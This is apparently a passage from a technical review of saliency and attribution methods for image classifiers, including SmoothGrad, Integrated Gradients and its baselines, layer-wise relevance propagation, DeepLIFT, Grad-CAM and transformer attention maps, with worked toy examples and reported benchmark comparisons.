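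Plain gradients produce speckled maps and give zero to inputs whose effect has saturated, such as x₁ and x₂. A network's local weights change over tiny distances. *SmoothGrad* shows that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along a line between two images that look identical to a person, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly.

### Gradient times input

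A gradient is a rate, in units of score per unit of brightness. Multiplying it by the pixel's value turns it into an amount of score:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear classifier, gradient times input is exactly what each pixel contributes relative to a baseline of zero. In a ReLU network without biases, the products also sum to the score. Doubling every pixel value doubles the score and switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same all the way from zero to the image. Biases break this property. In the three-pixel example the products are (0, 0, 0.4), and the missing 1.0 is in the local bias. Gradient times input therefore corrects the units but does not fix saturation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network, gives the same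 map up to a scaling factor.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but *SmoothGrad* warns that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero never show up, so if zero means black, the map of a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. Many programs shift the pixel scale so that zero is mid-grey or the average colour, so pixels of that colour disappear instead. Gradient times input therefore has a baseline too, which the user may have set without noticing.

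### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. The program makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

*SmoothGrad* recommends a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, or about 25 to 50 grey levels. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies hardly changes the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, the paper reports that its maps were more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Coherence was judged by eye, so this result is evidence of the maps' plausibility.

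With enough noisy copies, a SmoothGrad map is the exact sensitivity map of a blurred score, the mean of f over all noisy versions of the image, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. The plain gradient often predicts the network's response only for pixel changes of a fraction of a grey level, so the blurred score may be closer to what a user wants to know about. But it is a different function from the classifier's own score, and it depends on how the classifier handles noisy images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. It measures the resulting error by the probability of such values, which it puts at up to 12.6 per cent.

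SmoothGrad does little about saturation. With 15 per cent noise, the three-pixel classifier's ReLU switches on in only about one in a million noisy copies, so the map is still practically (0, 0, 0.4). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance, but SmoothGrad's values do not add up to any difference in score.

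### Integrated Gradients

To get past saturation, a method has to look at the gradient where the score is still rising. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), does this by following the score from the baseline x′ to the image x along a straight line:

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

With a black baseline, this is the picture getting gradually brighter. Let h(α) = f(γ(α)) be the score at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term per pixel:

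h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α))

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of a rate of change is the total change. Therefore

f(x) − f(x′) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

Each term of the last sum is one pixel's Integrated Gradients value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

A pixel's score is the change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the path. The derivation also proves completeness, since the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). ReLUs put finitely many kinks in h but leave it continuous, so the theorem applies piece by piece.

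In the three-pixel example with a black baseline, the line runs through the images (α, α, α). While α is below 0.5, the ReLU is on and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.4). Above 0.5, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.4). The average gradient along the line is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Each pixel changes by 1, so the map equals this average, and its scores sum to 1.4.

Real networks have no formula for the integral, so the program adds up gradients at m points:

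IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, only two of the five points in the three-pixel example lie below 0.5. The result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which sums to 1.2. With m = 25, it is (0.48, 0.48, 0.4), which sums to 1.36. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total. A map therefore takes up to a few hundred backward passes instead of one.

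The proof of completeness doesn't depend on the line being straight. Any smooth path from x′ to x gives contributions that add up to the same total:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Switching the pixels on from left to right is one such path, so its values of (1, 0, 0.4) also sum to 1.4. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that once the path is fixed, this integral is the only rule that satisfies a natural set of axioms, but the choice of path is still free.

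Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. If a path raises one pixel ahead of another, one can construct a function that depends on both in the same way but for which the path gives more credit to the lagging pixel. The argument covers only single paths. Shapley values average over many paths and also treat interchangeable pixels alike. Suppose a function returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input is (1, 3) with a black baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is smaller all along the line, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

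"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The resulting map of pixel scores was concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive scores around their edges and negative scores inside. The paper concluded that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. A map of absolute values would have shown only that the lesions mattered.

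### What a black baseline hides

Every Integrated Gradients value contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that already has its baseline value gets no credit, however large the gradient. For example, the single-pixel classifier f = 1 − x detects darkness. A black pixel (x = 0) has a score of 1, but so does a black baseline, so the pixel gets no credit. With a white baseline, it gets (0 − 1) · (−1) = 1.

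Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The low score is not enough by itself. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but if they used it as a baseline for elephants, features of the photograph would show up in the map. The team chose black because it meets both conditions and tends to give cleaner edges, although they accept noise as an alternative. A black baseline still gives the pixels of the black ball no attribution, because they match the baseline.

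### Other baselines and other paths

One response is to use many baselines. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats a constant baseline as a source of bias and explains that averaging makes any one baseline less likely to dominate the result. Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws the baselines from the training data. In practice, the program picks a random training image and a random point on the line from it to x, computes one gradient there, and repeats. The contributions then add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines. If the three-pixel example uses black and mid-grey baselines equally often, the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.2) average to (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which sums to 0.8, or 1.4 minus the average baseline score of 0.6.

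Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, changed the path instead. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients or Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. If L(α) is the image blurred with scale α, a pixel's value is

∫ ∂f/∂L(α) · ∂L(α)/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

A black pixel surrounded by bright ones becomes grey under blur, so it changes along the path and can receive credit. The user no longer picks a colour, though the fully blurred image still acts as a baseline. Xu and colleagues defend this path by arguing that blurring only destroys structure. Fading in a picture from random noise can create shapes that were never in it, and their starfish example has spurious marks outside the relevant region. They expect averaging over several noise images to reduce the problem only somewhat.

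The blur path also shows the scale at which evidence appears. On a network trained on ImageNet, most of the score for a steel arch bridge built up as the blur's width fell from 6 to 3, and most of the score for a Maltese dog built up as it fell from 3 to 0. Presumably the network recognises the bridge by its overall shape and the dog's breed by fine detail. In another image, the network labelled a container "eggnog". Blur IG marked the packaging label, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline marked the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour but without the label as "water jug", which supports the blur map here.

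*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) separates scales more directly. It describes the image by wavelet coefficients, each representing detail of one size at one place, and computes SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients for the coefficients instead of the pixels. Its map for an elephant gives separate values to fine texture, contours and coarse edges at the same spot.

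Guided Integrated Gradients, or Guided IG, lets the classifier determine the path. Its inventors, whose reasoning *IDGI* (2023) reports, argued that the score surface curves sharply and that large gradients along the line have too much influence on the map. As *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) states the rule, the method looks for the path that minimises

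Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂γᵢ(t) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

In practice, the method first moves the pixels that currently have small gradients. The pixels' scores still add up to the same total. Each pixel only moves between its baseline value and its real value, so a black pixel on a black baseline never moves and still gets a score of zero.

The most elaborate responses use generative models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. They do so because half-faded photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's gradients on them may mean little. Zhang and colleagues consider all flows that carry a cloud of noise images to the distribution of real images and choose the one with the least average squared speed. To explain a picture, their program runs a learned approximation of that flow backwards to find the noise image the picture would have come from, then collects gradients along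 the route. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal flow of this kind moves every image in a straight line. With an ideal flow, the method is therefore Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline matched to the picture, and any curve in the route comes from the approximation.

### Does the baseline or the path matter more?

A method that replaces the black image with noise and the straight line with a curve changes two things at once. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate them by writing every path as a straight line plus a deviation:

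γ(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

The baseline x₀ determines the total score to explain. The deviation ξ can only redistribute this total among the pixels, and it has no effect if the pixels don't interact.

They applied this split to earlier work before running their own experiments. One diffusion-based method averages the gradients along its path without multiplying them by the steps between images, which breaks completeness. For f(x) = x, it returns 1 even when the score has risen by only one half. Another method steers its paths with a network trained on nearly the same measure that is later used to test the method. In its published results, it keeps 96 to 99 per cent of its best performance with the steering turned off.

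Their experiments tested four hypotheses: that curved paths are unnecessary, that matching each image with its own noise baseline is unnecessary, that plain random noise works as well as a generative model, and that averaging over baselines helps more than averaging over paths. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, plus 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all correctly classified, and two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2. The generative paths came from PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model whose paths curve more. They compared fifteen methods on nine metrics. Five measure faithfulness by altering pixels, three measure whether the map falls on the object, and one measures whether the map changes with the class.

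The plain noise baseline needs no generative model. The program draws each colour value from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, and sets anything outside that range to the nearest limit. About one value in six ends up fully black, so a black pixel differs from its baseline in most draws. For each hypothesis, Kavak and Wachinger ran 48 statistical tests per generative model, one for each available combination of data set, network and metric.

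| Comparison | First option better | No clear difference | Second option better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or curve, PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or curve, diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another image's noise or its own, PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Another image's noise or its own, diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Plain noise or generative path, PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Plain noise or generative path, diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
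| 16 noise baselines or 16 paths from one | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The claim in the paper's summary that straightening the paths preserves or improves quality holds for the diffusion model, but for PixelDiT the curve won slightly more often than the line, including in all six tests on one of the correlation measures. The evidence against matched baselines is more consistent. Giving each picture another picture's noise image improved the deletion result in all twelve settings, although matching was supposed to be an advantage of the generative approach.

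The best method overall was a simple one that draws 16 noise baselines, computes Integrated Gradients along a straight line from each, and averages the maps. It ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, where gradient times input and Guided IG led. This ranking leaves out three methods that were run only on ResNet-50. One of them, Guided Grad-CAM, hit the object more often, but its maps barely differed when the class changed.

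The averages below come from the same experiments. The deletion score measures how much of the class probability remains as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and the insertion score measures how quickly it recovers as they are restored. Class similarity compares the map with the map for another class chosen at random.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
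|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.530 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| One noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did worse than gradient times input on all five measures of faithfulness, even though it satisfies a set of axioms and used a hundred times as much computation. This may be partly due to the pixel scale. Zero meant mid-grey in these experiments, so the implicit baseline for gradient times input was mid-grey rather than black.

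The faithfulness tests may also favour the winning method, because they replace deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey and so to the centre of the noise. Kavak and Wachinger chose that colour to avoid favouring methods with a black baseline, but it may put those methods at a disadvantage. Such a bias would not explain why plain noise did as well as the generative paths, which also start from noise.

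The winning method also takes more computation than most of its rivals, with about 1,600 gradients per image compared with about 100. With a single noise baseline and 100 steps, it computes as many gradients as they do and still matches or beats the generative paths. But for the same number of gradients, averaging nine short paths from one noise baseline gave better deletion and insertion scores, 0.114 and 0.398, than one straight line. The study didn't test nine noise baselines with equally few steps, so the best way to use a small number of gradients is still unknown. Kavak and Wachinger also left out methods that follow curves through the compressed internal space of a generative model, and they note that generative models may still be useful for explanations that need realistic alternative pictures.

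### Checking a run

The first check is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the map and f(x) − f(x′). Computing both scores requires only two runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps if the gap is too large, and their limit of 5 per cent is reasonable. For a map averaged over several baselines, the sum should equal f(x) minus the average of the baselines' scores. When the image and the baseline have nearly the same score, a percentage is meaningless, and the small difference suggests that the baseline may contain the evidence.

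Errors in different pixels can cancel, so the gap can be small even when individual pixels' values are inaccurate. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps is a stricter test. Averaging the gradients at both ends of each step, as Kavak and Wachinger did for the noise baselines, usually reduces the error with little extra computation.

Neither check can show that the baseline or the path was a good choice, since the gap shrinks to zero for any baseline or path with enough steps. The user should therefore repeat the run with black, white and noise baselines, especially when dark or bright areas could matter. A region that gets credit under all of them is a more reliable finding than one that gets credit under only one. With random baselines, the user can also split the draws into two halves and compare their average maps. The random error is inversely proportional to the square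 root of the number of draws, so averaging 16 draws gives a quarter of the error of a single draw.

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, even one with a uniqueness theorem, and that anyone who publishes an attribution map should report the choices behind it. For a path method, these are the output explained, the pixel scale, the baseline or the distribution it came from, the path, and the number of steps. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an area is blank because the classifier ignored those pixels or because they matched the baseline.

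## Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only the real image and a single backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients collects gradients at dozens or hundreds of altered images. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and continues layer by layer until the score reaches the pixels.

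### A set of constraints

Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP in 2015, define it by a set of constraints and leave the algorithm open. Every unit j has a relevance R_j, its portion of the score, and the relevance of the output unit is the score itself. Unit j sends a message R_{i←j} to each of its inputs i, under two conditions:

R_j = Σᵢ R_{i←j}, over all inputs i of unit j

R_i = Σⱼ R_{i←j}, over all units j that receive input from i

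Each unit passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the relevances in every layer add up to f(x). This property, usually called conservation, is completeness applied layer by layer. Bach and colleagues also suggest that an input that did more to activate a unit should get a message at least as large as one that did less, but many rules satisfy both constraints.

The simplest rule divides in proportion. Let a_i be the output of unit i, w_ij the weight from i to j, and z_ij = a_i·w_ij the term that i adds to unit j's sum. If z_j is that sum including the bias, input i gets the fraction z_ij/z_j of R_j. The fractions explode when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The ε-rule therefore adds a small stabiliser:

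R_{i←j} = R_j · z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))

The αβ-rule divides the positive and the negative terms separately:

R_{i←j} = R_j · (α·z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ − β·z_ij⁻/z_j⁻), with α − β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ is z_ij if z_ij is positive and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive terms. Similarly, z_ij⁻ and z_j⁻ are the negative counterparts.

The rules differ most in how they treat negative evidence. Under the ε-rule, an input that works against a unit gets relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to its effect. If the terms are 100 and −99, the two inputs get 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance, which makes the heatmaps noisy. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive inputs always share twice the unit's relevance and the negative inputs share minus one times it, however strong or weak the negative inputs are. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*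 (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends this setting for its sharp heatmaps. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative terms get nothing, so if the score is positive, no pixel can be shown as evidence against the class.

Biases add to the score but aren't pixels. If z_j includes the bias, the bias keeps its fraction of the relevance, and the map adds up to less than the score. If z_j leaves the bias out, the map adds up to the score, but the inputs get credit for a constant. The αβ-rule has the same two options. It also needs an exception for units without negative terms, which would otherwise pass on α times their relevance.

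### One score, several divisions

A second small network shows how much depends on the rule. It has two inputs, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − a₂) = 3

f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 3

At the output, the terms are 6 from h₁ and −3 from h₂. With ε near zero, the ε-rule gives the two units those values as their relevances. The terms in h₁ are 2 and 1, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 for a₁ and 2 for a₂. The terms in h₂ are 4 and −1, so its relevance of −3 splits into −4 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. Adding the shares for a₁ and for a₂ gives the map (4 − 4, 2 + 1) = (0, 3).

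With α = 1 and β = 0, h₂ gets a score of 0, and h₁ passes back its score of 3 as 2 and 1. Other values of α and β give different results. The γ-rule, a popular compromise, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, then divides the score in proportion to the resulting contributions.

| Rule | a₁ | a₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε near 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 3 |
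| α = 2, β = 1 (α = 1 at h₁, which has no negative terms) | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five maps conserve the score but differ in which input they rank higher and even in the sign they give a₁, so conservation alone does not determine how to divide the score between the inputs. Setting a₁ to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting a₂ to zero lowers it by 3. The Shapley values with a zero baseline are 0.5 and 2.5. The last row ranks the inputs in the wrong order for predicting the effect of removing them.

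Deletion tests on real networks also count against that rule. In one such test from 2015, LRP had beaten plain gradients and deconvolution. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared LRP's own rules by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with random colours and measuring the area under the falling score, where lower is better. On ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, ε = 1 did best, α = 2, β = 1 came fourth of five, and α = 1, β = 0 came last. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the area was 37 with ε = 0.01 and 56 with α = 2, β = 1. Setting ε = 1 also loses more of the score in the backward pass than ε = 0.01 does, so a rule can rank pixels well without conserving the score exactly.

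### When LRP is gradient times input

For networks of ReLUs, the ε-rule with ε near zero is a familiar method in disguise. Divide each unit's relevance by its output and call the result c_i. The rule then becomes

c_i = R_i/a_i = Σⱼ w_ij · R_j/z_j

If unit j is active, z_j equals a_j, and the last factor is c_j. If it is inactive, its output and relevance are both zero. So c_i is the sum of w_ij·c_j over the active units, which is the chain rule for the gradient. Since c is 1 at the output, c_i at the pixels is ∂f/∂x_i, and the relevance of pixel i is x_i·∂f/∂x_i. The proof requires z_j to include the bias, and max pooling to send all relevance to the unit with the largest value.

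The ε-rule therefore fails in the same way as gradient times input. In the three-pixel example, its map is again (0, 0, 0.4). Leaving the bias out of the denominator conserves the score but makes the map worse, because x₃, the least important pixel, then gets the whole 1.4. The αβ-rule doesn't solve the problem either, because any proportional rule gives zero to a unit whose output is zero.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

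Despite its poor deletion results, the α = 1, β = 0 rule has a derivation behind it. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015, treats each unit's relevance as a small function of its inputs and expands that function around a point where the relevance vanishes. Samek and colleagues outline the argument:

1. Assume that R_j = a_j·c_j, where c_j is a positive constant.
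2. Scale down all inputs with positive weights together until the unit is about to switch off. This gives the reference point ã.
3. Give each input the first-order term of the expansion, its slope w_ij·c_j times the distance it moved, a_i − ã_i.

Each input with a positive weight moves in proportion to its value, and the other inputs stay where they are. The terms add up to R_j, so

R_{i←j} = R_j · a_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_h a_h·w_hj⁺

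For h₂ in the example, step 2 lowers a₁ from 2 to 0.5 and leaves a₂ unchanged. All of h₂'s relevance would go to a₁, and the suppressing effect of a₂ is left out of the calculation.

The weak point is the first step, because c_j itself changes with the inputs. Samek and colleagues reply that it changes very little, since two nested sums dilute the effect of any one input. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) are not persuaded. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, they argue that the theory needs a unit's relevance to equal its activation at every layer, which is true only at the last. They also proved that, under the theory's own assumption, adding the higher-order terms leads to the same rule, so the first-order approximation is not the source of the problem.

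Pixels need a separate rule because their values may be negative after rescaling. If pixels range from l to h, the rule replaces each term with x_i·w_ij − l·w_ij⁺ − h·w_ij⁻. A black pixel can then receive some of the score because it isn't white. For the darkness detector f = 1 − x, this rule gives a black pixel the full score of 1, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave it 0.

### DeepLIFT

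DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje presented in its full form in 2017, gets past the switched-off ReLU by bringing back the baseline. The program runs the network on both the image and the baseline and records the difference at every unit. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each non-linear function with the ratio of differences

m_j = Δ(output of j) / Δ(input of j)

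In the three-pixel example with a black baseline, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so m = (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The score subtracts the ReLU's output, and x₁ and x₂ each lower the ReLU's input by 1, so each gets (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. With 0.4 for x₃, the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Integrated Gradients gives the same map, but this method needs only two runs of the network and one backward pass.

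DeepLIFT and LRP lose implementation invariance because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of differences.

Zimmermann and Loho use this freedom in SplitLRP. They rewrite a network as two parts and pass relevance back through both, so relevance can reach all three pixels in the three-pixel example.

### LRP for Fisher vectors

LRP works on any computation that can be divided into layers, not just neural networks. Bach and colleagues used it to explain the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier's last step is linear, so the relevance of each entry in the normalised vector is its own term of the weighted sum plus an equal share of the bias. Each entry is a sum over the image's local descriptors, and the ε-rule divides the entry's relevance among them. LRP then spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its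 patch.

The rule that LRP had used for older classifiers of this family relied on mostly non-negative entries, but the entries of a Fisher vector take both signs and partly cancel. Bach and colleagues therefore used large stabilisers, ε = 1 and ε = 100, which keep the fractions small but absorb part of the score, so the maps do not add up exactly to the score. Deleting regions in the order the maps ranked them still lowered the score faster than deleting them in random order. The relevance passes back through the length normalisation entry by entry, so the maps do not show how one region, such as a patch of sky, rescales the effect of another, such as a wheel.

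### Altered backward passes

Two older methods change the gradient computation in a simpler way. Let z be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and r the signal that reaches it in the backward pass.

| Method | Signal that passes the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | r if z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | r if r > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | r if z > 0 and r > 0 |

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used deconvolution to show what activates the units inside a network, and Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues combined it with the ordinary gradient in guided backpropagation. In the network with h₁ and h₂, the signals passed back to the two units are 2 and −1. The gradient uses both signals and gives (0, 3). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation drop the −1 and give (2, 2). The gradient for a₁ is zero because two paths cancel, and dropping the −1 removes that cancellation. The output of these two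 methods is neither the gradient of the score nor a division of the score into parts.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, doesn't go back to the pixels at all. It stops at a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids or channels, often 7 by 7 cells, each responding to some learned feature. Let A_k(u) be the value of channel k at cell u. The program averages the gradient of the class score over the n cells of each channel and uses the result as the channel's weight:

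w_k = (1/n) · Σ_u ∂f/∂A_k(u)

M(u) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k·A_k(u))

It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In a network that averages each channel over all cells and ends with one linear layer, the values before the final ReLU add up to the score minus its bias, so the map properly divides the score among the cells. But each cell depends on a large part of the image, while enlarging the grid treats the cell as mainly describing the patch beneath it.

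LayerCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient, which makes earlier, finer layers usable. Zimmermann and Loho ran many of these methods on VGG16, a convolutional network. The pointing column gives the share of images in which the brightest pixel lies on the object. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Pointing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
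| LRP, γ = 0.25, at the pixels | 0.68 | 1.92 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| Guided backpropagation, early layer | 0.88 | 2.30 |
| Grad-CAM++, late layer | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| LayerCAM, middle layer | 0.80 | 2.47 |
| SplitLRP, late layer | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 1.59 |

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, finds the object but does worse than a random map at finding the pixels whose removal hurts the classifier's prediction. SplitLRP has the same problem, although its maps changed least when the image changed slightly. Zimmermann and Loho selected the best layer for only some methods, so small differences between methods mean little.

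### The same map for every class

A more serious complaint about LRP is that its maps may not depend on the class. Gu and colleagues applied the α = 1, β = 0 rule to three trained convolutional networks, using the special rule at the pixels. For each photograph, they drew maps for the three most likely classes and another for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical.

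They blame the record of which ReLUs were on and which units won the pooling steps. It is the same for every class, and it decides which pixels can receive relevance. This can't be the whole explanation, because it says where relevance may go but not how much goes there, and the plain gradient uses the same record. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf add the missing part in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). With α = 1 and β = 0, every unit hands out non-negative fractions that add up to one. Repeating such a division mixes the relevance, much as repeated stirring mixes paint. Suppose each layer has two units and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third across. Two classes that start from opposite units end up like this:

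| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 4 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |

The difference shrinks to a third with every layer, and real networks have many more than four layers. Negative fractions can stop the mixing, since differences may then grow as well as shrink. Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity to late layers in guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several forms of LRP, but not in DeepLIFT. Tests that randomise a network's weights also reveal this insensitivity.

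Some similarity between maps is legitimate, since two breeds of dog share most of their evidence and even gradient-based maps for different classes overlap a good deal. But this does not justify the similarity between maps for ten random classes.

Gu and colleagues propose a fix called contrastive LRP. The program makes one map for the class and a second for its opposite, either by spreading the same score over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the class's weights in the last layer. It then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive part. This removes what the two maps share, so the zebra's map differs from the elephant's. However, the result no longer explains the score. If both maps add up to the same total, their difference adds up to zero before the program discards the negative values.

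The other remedy is to use the ε-rule near the output, where classes differ, and keep rules that favour positive terms for the lower layers. This keeps more of the class information but adds another choice that the theory doesn't determine.

### Why transformers need their own rules

In vision transformers, two operations stop gradient times input from adding up to the score. One is the attention step, which multiplies weights by values. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each pixel 1, a total of 2 for a score of 1. The other is layer normalisation, which makes the total too small. It subtracts the mean from a patch vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. The simpler fraction x₁/(x₁ + x₂) is also unchanged by doubling. At (3, 1) its value is 0.75, but gradient times input gives 3/16 and −3/16,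 which sum to zero.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove in general that if two parts of a network each conserve the score, multiplying their outputs doubles it and dividing one by the other reduces it to zero. Layer normalisation also drives the total towards zero.

Some older convolutional networks had a milder form of the problem because they divided each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours. Binder and colleagues handled this with a Taylor expansion, which can give the suppressing neighbours relevance of the opposite sign. With the ε-rule, the expansion gave better deletion results than treating the divisor as a constant.

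For transformers, many recent methods have gone back to treating some terms as constants in the backward pass. They fix the divisor of each normalisation step, which makes the step linear, and they fix the attention weights, so relevance flows only through the values. They treat smooth activation functions such as GELU as the input times a fixed gate. The relevance then adds up to the original score, provided the biases are assigned their share. But a patch gets credit only for the information it passes on. If a collar on a dog makes the network attend to the face, the map doesn't show the collar's role in directing that attention.

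AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, tries to include the relevance that passes through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product evenly between the two factors and carries the attention weights' half back through the softmax with a Taylor expansion. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that holds the attention weights fixed. The Taylor version retained 0.29 of the relevance and the fixed-weight version 0.82, but the Taylor version located objects better on a standard vision transformer.

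### Maps from attention weights

A separate line of work starts from the attention weights. Attention rollout, from Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema (2020), averages the weights over the parallel attention heads of each block, adds the identity matrix to allow for the skip connection, and multiplies the matrices of all blocks. The row for the summary vector then gives each patch's share. Rollout does not account for what the patches contain or use the class score, so an image gets the same map for "cat" and "dog".

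In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf introduced a method whose explanation depends on the class being explained. It computes the relevance of every attention weight with LRP, multiplies it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and combines the results across blocks as rollout does. A second version from the same year skips LRP and multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

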